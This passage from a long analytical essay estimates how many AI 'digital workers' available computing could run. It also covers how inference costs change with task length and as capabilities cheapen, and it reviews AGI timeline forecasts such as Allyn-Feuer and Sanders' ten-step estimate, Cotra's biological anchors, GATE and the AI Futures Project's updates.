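| Computing rate of the brain | 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours | 100,000 | 14 |

The first and last rows differ mainly because the brain, on this estimate, does far more arithmetic per thought than GPT-5 does per token. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours thinks about eight a second, so the brain would use 120 trillion operations on each. GPT-5 needed about half a trillion per token, about 230 times fewer. The brain calculation also counts 24 hours a day, although an employee works only eight, which triples the gap to about 700 times.

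The brain's computing rate is very uncertain, and a language model doesn't have to match it. The METR row is the most useful of the three because it is based on the tokens a real model used to finish real tasks. But it covers only software, and other work may need more or fewer tokens. For instance, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

Even the METR method depends on which tokens a forecaster counts. *Compute as People*, an essay that makes a similar conversion, cites METR's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In each eight-hour run, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens but read 29 million, because they kept rereading earlier text. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would support 38 million workers if only output counts, but about 640,000 if input counts too. The right figure is probably somewhere between, since a provider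 that keeps the KV cache can reuse most of the input with little computation.

*Compute as People* estimates that an hour of expert work takes half an H100-hour. At that rate, all of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at once, less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. But the essay gets half an H100-hour by dividing a cost of $6 per hour of expert work by Amazon's retail price of about $12 per H100-hour. At Pope's price of $2, $6 would rent three H100-hours, and the estimate would fall to 1.3 million people.

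### The estimate with newer inputs

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used around half of them to serve customers. That half could run about 13 million digital workers if a day's work still took as much computing as in Epoch AI's median estimate. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled again in 2026 and the split stayed the same, the number would now be about 50 million.

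The world is expected to have about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At the median rate, they could run about 770 million digital workers, nearly as many as there are human knowledge workers. At the brain's rate, they could run 11 million. Both figures assume that all of this capacity runs digital workers and none is used for training.

The number of tokens per task is harder to update. Epoch AI estimated it from one-hour tasks, but the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Longer tasks usually mean longer context, which Epoch AI notes that its estimate doesn't model in detail. Its later calculation for the newest Nvidia chips shows how much context can matter. If one day's work takes a million output tokens, those chips could run 1.7 billion workers with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 43 million with 128,000.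 Both figures are rough, and the second is probably too low for agents.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

The calculation so far assumes that an hour of work takes the same amount of computing whether it is part of a short task or a long one. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether that was true. If the length of the tasks that models can do triples each year while the cost of each task rises tenfold, AI becomes less competitive with people even as its time horizon grows. Ord compares this to Formula 1, where the cars' performance is possible but not practical.

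He defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. He estimated it from METR's chart for GPT-5, on which a human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 went from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on 90-minute tasks, which it would fail half the time.

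Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart included few models and that METR seems to have estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from the price of o1, so those estimates may be several times too high.

Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that AI can cost more simply because it is doing larger tasks. A person also charges eight times as much for eight hours as for one. The important measure is whether AI's cost is rising as a share of the human cost, and Greenblatt suspected that it wasn't for most of the progress in 2025. He illustrated this with invented data, so it is an argument about what to measure. He allows for exceptions in work that is easy to check,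 where he thinks a model might need eight times the computing to double the length of its tasks, which would make each hour four times as expensive.

A more serious problem with reading hourly costs off METR's chart is that the chart shows the largest budget a model may spend on any one task. That budget has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the model's time horizon, because the horizon partly reflects successes on those tasks. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of an ordinary hour of work. In METR's data on individual attempts, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29 at list prices.

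In the same data, AI's cost as a share of the human cost did not rise. Successive frontier models completed tasks near their time horizons for around 3% of what a person would cost. If a company refused to spend more than 1/32 of the human cost on a task, the time horizon it could afford would still have doubled about every three months. This evidence comes mostly from successful attempts, which may have been the easier ones, and it predates models with 27-hour horizons. For complete runs on RE-Bench, *Compute as People* puts eight hours of agent work at $123, against $1,855 for a human expert, or about 7%. Ord was right to raise the question, but his answer was probably wrong for the models he studied.

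Failed attempts affect the cost of automation more than the price of a single attempt does. On a task as long as its 50% time horizon, a model needs two attempts on average, and somebody has to recognise which one worked. If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of a task, the model succeeds once in eight attempts on a task three times that long. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price, eight cost about a quarter of it. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the model needs 1,024 attempts, which cost about 30 times the human price. Cheaper chips hardly help with a task of that length, but a model with twice the horizon would need only 32 attempts. Splitting a long job into shorter ones also helps if somebody can check each part.

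### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Ord compared models that were among the best available when they came out. A company that wants to automate a particular job can wait until a cheaper model is able to do it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this point in reply to a related essay by Ord. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

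Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given AI capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If it cost $50,000 to have the first capable AI copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at the faster rate the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Epoch AI's current summary gives a much wider range, 9 to 900 times a year. But Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that its earlier analysis of price trends left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and that models may have scored too high on tests whose questions were in their training data. For agents, 5 to 10 times a year is the safer assumption.

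The list price of a token falls much more slowly than the cost of a given task. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the token price halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means it falls by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Most of the saving must therefore come from smaller models learning to do what larger ones did and from models needing fewer tokens for the same task, and a forecast based only on token prices would miss it.

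Both sources of savings could slow down. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones also seem more brittle, and benchmarks overstate their ability. If that brittleness shows up mainly in long, messy jobs, the cost of an automated office worker is falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

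### Turning a cost penalty into years

Suppose that a method of learning on the job multiplies the computing needed for an hour of work by a penalty, *P*, and that capacity grows *g* times a year. The chips will support the original number of workers once capacity has grown by a factor of *P*. That happens when *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *P*, so

delay in years = ln(*P*) ÷ ln(*g*).

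At Epoch AI's expected growth of 3.4 times a year, offsetting a penalty of 20 takes ln(20) ÷ ln(3.4) = 3.00 ÷ 1.22, or about 2.4 years. Offsetting a penalty of 580 takes 5.2 years. The penalty for serving a single user on an ideal rack was 20 if the rack read only the active weights and 580 if it read all of them. The more realistic set-up with four chips had a penalty of 150, and a penalty of 2 was a reasonable guess for low-rank adapters.

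Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the penalty, a penalty 29 times as large makes the delay only a little more than twice as long. So Pope's and Patel's rough figures are good enough for a forecast, as long as growth continues.

The formula leaves out the falling cost of a given ability, which has the same effect as adding chips. If that cost falls fivefold a year, better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.3, which is already included in the growth of capacity. Multiplying the remaining factor of about 3.8 by the 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity gives effective growth of about 13-fold a year. The table shows the delay in years with and without these savings.

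| Penalty | Capacity grows 2.5 times a year | 3.4 times | 4.6 times | 3.4 times, with software savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 580 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

With the savings, even the largest penalty causes a delay of two and a half years instead of five. The last column may be too optimistic for private copies, though, because developers make models cheaper partly by making them sparser, which doesn't reduce the memory a private copy needs.

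The savings also can't begin until a model can do the job. If models first become able to learn on the job in 2030, that ability will start getting cheaper only then, regardless of how chatbot prices change before that.

The delays would be much longer if computing capacity grew more slowly. If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, capacity would take about eight years to grow twentyfold, instead of 2.4 years.

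However, a penalty causes no delay if there are enough spare chips to absorb it. Suppose that when AI learns to do a job, the world has five times as many chips as it would need to run all the workers from shared weights. A penalty of 20 then leaves a shortage of only a factor of four, which takes about 1.1 years to make up if capacity grows 3.4 times a year. The number of spare chips depends on the conversion from chips to workers, so uncertainty in that conversion matters a great deal. The formula covers only the scale milestone, not the cost milestone.

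### Using the first AI workers for research

A shortage of chips for automating the whole economy might not matter much if AI companies assign their first digital workers to AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs have about 10,000 employees in total, and not all of them are researchers. A few thousand good automated researchers would therefore add a lot to the labs' research staff, but would be too few to affect the job market directly.

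*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* estimates how many there might be at first. It assumes that the first AIs as good as top human experts cost ten times as much as those experts, who cost $300 an hour. It gives a leading company $15 million worth of computing per hour, a projection for about three years ahead from OpenAI's spending of $5 billion a year. An AI can also work about four hours for every hour in a person's working week. The result is

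$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

Earlier estimates put the number of AI copies that could run at once in the tens or hundreds of millions. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts fewer simultaneous copies if a model's ability depends on using more computing power for each task.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. On the same assumptions, all of that computing would support about 6,000 expert-level researchers. The essay predicted that such a shortage would be brief. A year and a half after OpenAI trained GPT-4, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper, an improvement of about 20-fold a year. If efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the computing needed for 20,000 researchers would support a million about a year later.

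Research also avoids most of the penalty for private weights, because a lab's agents are the kind of swarm Nesov described. A few thousand agents sharing one copy of the weights would fill several efficient batches on racks like Epoch AI's. The penalty factor would then be close to 1 and the delay close to zero, even if the same method would take years to reach small firms.

The main reply is that AI research is itself short of computing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs have more ideas than chips to test them on. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing. Chips used to run digital researchers can't be used for experiments. The article concludes that a lab should run no digital researchers at all if their ideas are no better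 than those of the best human.

That conclusion is too strong, even on the Gemini researcher's numbers. If ten times the computing capacity makes research five times faster, research speed grows roughly as capacity to the power of 0.7. Taking a tenth of the chips away from experiments would then slow research by about 7%. Agents running on those chips would need to make everything else only about 8% faster to offset that loss.

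They could do that even without better ideas, for example by finding bugs before an expensive run starts. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. A tenth of those could run about 18,000 digital workers at the brain's computing rate, or more than a million at Epoch AI's median. Adding more agents would eventually bring little benefit, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. This wait limits how much a large workforce can speed up research, but the objection doesn't show that a small one would be useless.

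The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the source of Patel's point that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR gives this speedup a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's spending on computing was also growing about fourfold a year, so extra experiments may account for part of the speedup.

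Faster AI research would shorten the delay for everybody else by reducing the computing capacity needed to run AI. If software progress doubled in speed, that requirement would fall by a factor of 3.8², or about 14, each year instead of 3.8. With chips still growing 3.4 times a year, the delay from a penalty of 580 would fall from 2.5 years to about 1.6. The growth in chips would still depend on new memory factories.

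## A forecast that multiplies the conditions together

The delays worked out so far apply only if AI can eventually do the job. A forecaster who doubts this can give each condition a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, did this with ten conditions and got a 0.4% chance. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the forecast for a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45%.

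The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the AI must also be in use on a large scale by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including computing, robot bodies and a share of the training. Their forecast therefore covers the capability, cost and scale milestones together, for both physical and office work. They thought an AI as clever as a person but too expensive for most jobs might well exist by 2043, but it would not count as AGI under this definition.

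### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Step | Probability by 2043 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
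| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 0.4% |

The steps for learning, running cost and chips together lower the result by a factor of 34, because 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.46 ≈ 0.029. A reader who is certain of all three and accepts the other seven numbers gets 13.6% instead of 0.4%. Being certain of only one raises the result much less, to 2.5% for running cost, 1.0% for learning or 0.9% for chips.

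The forecast also depends heavily on the deadline. For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drop the learning step, raise the probability of the running-cost condition to 75% and that of the chip condition to 99%, and get an overall probability of 41%.

### Where the three numbers come from

The 40% estimate for learning mostly reflects how long people take to learn. They learn valuable skills by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, which takes 20 to 30 years from birth for a complex profession. Each attempt builds on the last, so faster computers don't help much. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. If AI that learned exactly as people do arrived just before 2043, the first AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073.

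Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw three ways around this. Developers could build realistic simulations of the work, collect huge records of people doing it, or have many copies of an AI practise in the real world and update a shared model. They doubted that anyone could do this quickly for every kind of job. Their worry differs from Patel's. He wants an already trained model to learn a particular job in about six months, while their 30 years include everything a person learns from infancy.

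For running cost, they started with the human brain. Earlier estimates put its computing rate at around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on how often its connections fire. They multiplied this by about 1,000 because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron. They multiplied it by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, also computes when it decides not to fire. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and they assumed a price of $2.50 an hour, so matching the lower figure would cost

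10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ × $2.50 = $250,000 per hour.

The higher figure gives a cost of $2.5 million, which would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 to get below $25. Better chips could provide part of this. The forecast gives a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement in computing per dollar and 40% to a hundredfold one. The rest would have to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. This was so uncertain that the forecast spreads its probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a 100,000th of a brain's computing or less to 100,000 times a brain's or more. The combinations of chips and software that cost less than $25 have a total probability of about 16%. Several other combinations cost almost exactly $25 and seem to count as failures. If they counted as successes, the probability for this step would be about 25%.

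They calculated how many chips AI would need to do a tenth of the world's paid work, or a trillion hours a year. They assumed that chips in 2038 would be 100 times as good as an H100, with 50 on each silicon wafer. Running the AI would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers, and training it would take between 20,000 and a billion. Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year. They treated seven levels of chip demand as equally likely and guessed the chance that industry could meet each one.

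| Wafers needed | Power needed | Chance of getting both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 gigawatts | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 gigawatts | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 gigawatts | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 gigawatts | Under 1% |

The average is 46%. All three numbers rely heavily on guesses, and two of them come from spreading probability evenly over a huge range of computing needs.

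### Steps that rise and fall together

In the online discussion of the forecast, several critics objected that the steps are linked. For example, progress that makes AI cheaper would also attract money for chip factories. Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps is still valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with even odds at each, though a candidate who has survived five stages probably has better than even odds in the sixth.

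They say they avoided this mistake, and that their 46% for chips would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed AGI was on its way. Their tables partly support them. In the combinations that cost less than $25 an hour, running AI for a tenth of the world's work takes at most about 3 million wafers and 300 gigawatts. Leaving out training, interpolating between their odds for wafers and for power gives an average chance of a little over 50%, which is close to 46%.

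They were less careful with the later steps. A critic pointed out that their 70% for war depends largely on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the chip step already assumes a massive expansion of production, after which Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories.

### Routes the list leaves out

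The same critic noted that the list includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. A race between countries, an investment boom or a breakthrough by an early, expensive AGI could each put the world back on course for 2043. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the whole forecast to about 14%. Even if each has only a 1% chance, the forecast rises to about 3%.

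Sanders replied that they hadn't explicitly given these events any probability, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it would produce much higher numbers. This omission is a bigger problem for the 0.4% than linked steps are, because even a small probability outside the ten steps could exceed 0.4%. A lucky event would need to have a large effect, since most of the worlds that miss 2043 in their model probably miss it by many years, but a 1% chance of one doesn't seem excessive.

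Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider the most important of these routes, in which early AI speeds up the development of better AI. They thought it unlikely because earlier technologies had improved themselves only slowly. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. They also argued that research is limited more by money than by a shortage of clever people, since companies could hire many more of them than they do. METR's estimate that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress is some evidence against their view, though the estimate is uncertain.

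### Whether learning at human speed is enough

Other critics thought the learning step was unnecessary. Each human doctor has to be trained separately, but one trained AI can be copied to every hospital. Thousands of copies can also practise at once. One critic estimated that existing reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, each using many copies. If each round takes an hour, the training takes a little over a year.

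Sanders agreed with nearly all of this. He added that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI algorithms already existed, but would be if they arrived in, say, 2038. He still had doubts about practice in the real world. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and score every game for free, whereas companies developing self-driving cars have to send out fleets and pay people to check the results. He could not picture an AI learning to teach swimming by trial and error on thousands of children.

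The critics' argument is stronger for most jobs. Because an AI can be copied, the long training has to happen only once, and each employer's copy then has to learn only what a new employee learns in months. Copying doesn't help much if the first AI takes decades to train, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves list practice by many copies as a way to avoid that. Their 40% is in effect a guess about how well such practice would work.

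### The three inputs in late 2026

The forecast's deadline is 16 years away, so events since 2023 can't yet show whether it was right. But some of its inputs now look more plausible than others.

On learning, developers have used all three suggested ways around slow practice. They train models on huge collections of text and then in simulated workplaces, and Cursor pools the experience of many users. Models have learned to do long software tasks without a 30-year education, so 40% looks too low for office work. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also noted that GPT-4 couldn't learn continuously, and the *Earthborne Rangers* test suggests that fast training beforehand doesn't give a model that ability. We can also infer little from this evidence about physical jobs or jobs with slow feedback.

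The forecast's estimate of the computation needed to run AI has proved the least accurate, at least for tasks that AI can already do. GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work on METR's software tasks, at about half a trillion operations per token. Over eight hours, this comes to between 14 and 140 trillion operations per second, at least 700,000 times less than the lower brain estimate. This range is also well below the smallest of the ten possibilities in the forecast, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability of only 10%.

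Critics had seen signs of this in 2023. One pointed out that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴ operations per second, although driving occupies a good part of a human brain. Sanders answered that those cars still handled new places and unusual situations much worse than people, but said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. He estimated that this would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%, which would raise the final result to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

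Their forecast for hardware has held up much better. They expected computing per dollar to improve by about 27% a year, and the current rate is about 30%. Chip time now costs about as much as the $2.50 they assumed. Their main error was misjudging how much computing it takes to do useful work.

Even so, the $25 step is not complete, because no AI can yet do nearly all jobs at any price. An AI capable of that might need a private copy of a model much larger than Kimi, which could cost more than $25 an hour, not counting the cost of a robot.

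Chip production has grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought likely. By their figures, Nvidia was making the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s a year in early 2023. All chip makers together sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At 50 H100s per wafer, that would be 260,000 wafers, or somewhat fewer if newer chips get more computing power from the same silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had calculated that reaching 200,000 wafers a year, enough to supply a million over five years, would take 15 years of growth at 17%. The industry reached or came close to that rate in less than three years.

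They also warned that power plants for AI could cost $1 trillion, far more than any private investment ever made. The industry now spends nearly that much each year on chips and data centres. Even if spending stopped growing, AI would need about 80 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 100 gigawatts in the row they gave a 34% chance. But that row also requires 2 million wafers a year, around eight times the 2025 figure, and their count leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which is probably the tightest constraint today.

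The number of chips needed depends on how much computing it takes to do one person's work. At Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips expected by the end of 2026 could do the work of about 770 million people, more than the 500 million or so who do a tenth of the world's work. At 10²⁰ operations per second per person, they could do the work of only a few hundred people.

If a forecaster now gave learning 60%, and running cost and chips 80% each, and left the other seven numbers unchanged, the result would rise from 0.4% to about 5%. These three estimates are rough judgements. The other seven steps, which include robots, regulation and war, would then account for about two thirds of the remaining doubt, measured by how much each step shrinks the product.

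## Forecasts from computing growth, measured trends and expert judgement

Few forecasters give each condition its own probability, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did in 2023. Most extend a trend, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that models can finish, until it reaches a level they associate with human ability. Others rely on expert judgement. The forecast dates also depend on learning on the job, serving cost and chip supply, but forecasters often don't state what they assumed about these factors.

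### Early forecasts from computing power

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She used biology to make several guesses at how much computing the training would take. One was the amount a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest was the amount all animal brains did over evolution. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make training affordable under each guess. Her median forecast was about 2050, which she revised in 2022 to about 2040.

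Cotra allowed for slow feedback during training. If a model has to work for an hour before it gets feedback, each round of feedback takes 3,600 times as much computing as it would if the feedback came after a second. She didn't treat learning after deployment as a separate condition. The cost of running the trained model also had little effect on her forecast, because a developer who could afford such a training run could also afford to run many copies of the model.

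Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gives a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. In the model, AI takes over a task only when developers have trained a capable enough system and have enough chips to run it. Each automated task then speeds up work on chips and algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* builds on Matthew Barnett's computing-based framework, also from 2023. Users set how fast training spending, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow. The model multiplies these three quantities to get "effective" computing, compares it with the amount needed to train transformative AI, and gives a probability for each year. It leaves out the cost of running the trained AI.

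All these forecasts depend on how quickly effective computing grows. Suppose AI needs a million times more of it than today's largest training run used. Spending on chips has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to keep up the recent pace of sales, and computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these three rates multiply effective computing by about 8.6 a year, which would close the gap in 6.4 years. If spending stopped growing, it would take 9.1 years.

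### GATE

Epoch AI's 2025 model *GATE* connects this kind of calculation to the whole economy. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing left for inference determines how many digital workers do each one. An imaginary planner divides the chips between training and inference. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research, so growth can accelerate.

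*GATE* counts digital workers task by task, which matters when some tasks need far more computing than others. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of bookkeeping and project management, and a digital worker needs one chip for bookkeeping and 19 for project management. Ten million chips can run 500,000 workers of each kind. Project management uses 95% of the chips, so halving the computing needed for bookkeeping would increase the number of workers by less than 3%. If learning on the job greatly increases the computing needed for even a minority of tasks, those tasks could determine how many chips the economy needs.

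The date *GATE* gives for full automation depends on what its users assume about how much training that requires, how easily AI can replace human work and how much it costs to expand chip production quickly. Its standard version assumes the planner has perfect foresight. Real investors don't know whether AI will be able to do most jobs, and they may wait for evidence before paying for factories. An optional version includes this uncertainty, and Epoch AI expects it to show more moderate investment.

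*GATE* does not model learning on the job separately. The model leaves out the availability and quality of data and treats the economy as a fixed list of tasks. A user could represent private copies of the weights by raising the computing needed to run certain tasks. Knowledge that exists only inside one firm would be harder to represent, because in *GATE* a large enough training run makes any task automatable.

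### AI 2027 and its supply of chips

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes events month by month instead of giving a probability for each year. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

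The scenario includes continual learning. From January 2027 the company's model, Agent-2, never finishes training, and the company updates its weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. These updates are pooled into one shared model, so the company's agents can run in large batches without the cost of a private copy for each user. The scenario also avoids the problem of Patel's video editor, because Agent-2 mainly has to learn the work of the company that trains it.

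In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the chip supply behind the story. He projected that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that each chip's efficiency would grow 1.35-fold a year. Hardware has since grown faster than he projected.

| | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World computing, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
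| World computing, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 53 million |
| Spending on AI chips and data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Power needed, end of 2026 | 29 gigawatts | About 44 gigawatts |

Dean expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He estimates that 6% of them (roughly a million) could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second each. Running around the clock, these AIs would be equivalent to 150 million people working eight-hour days. This ratio of workers to H100-equivalents is close to Epoch AI's conversion based on human thinking speed and about ten times its median.

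The speed is also hard to reach. Five hundred words is roughly 650 tokens, and Erdil calculated a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3 on H100 chips. Dean relies on chips designed for inference and on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027.

Most of the company's other chips go to research, with 35% used for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic training data. Only about 20%, or 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, serve customers. At Epoch AI's median conversion, those chips could run about 45 to 60 million digital workers, around 5% of the number of human knowledge workers. *AI 2027* therefore predicts superhuman ability well before one company could supply enough AI for most office work. Dean also expects a wafer shortage to slow chip production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when superhuman AI would create the most demand for chips.

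### The AI Futures Project's newer dates

The team behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, has changed its dates several times and in both directions. Its current milestones are:

- An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that such a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers with no AI.
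- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Journalists then confused the model's output with the team's opinions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

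At that time Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030 by April. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he lowered this to one-year tasks. At his estimate that task length doubles every four months, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months.

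In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to date the Automated Coder besides METR's time horizons. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. In the simplest version, the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 with a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

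log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thinks underestimated the effect. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would move the forecast date to May 2029.

Programmers at AI companies measure uplift on their own work, so it already reflects whatever today's models lose by not learning on the job. But these programmers know the project and use AI to help them, so even a twentyfold speedup wouldn't prove that the AI could do the work without them. A reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on the update, and the reply was that AI will take over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how much people still contribute. That is reasonable for coding but less certain for the last part of the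 work to be automated, where people may contribute mainly what they remember.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic brought the forecast dates forward again. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the company's twofold acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, close to 2 to the power of 0.8. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

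They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
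| Extend the uplift gained per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All the forecasters on the team now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. According to a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI in August was November 2028.

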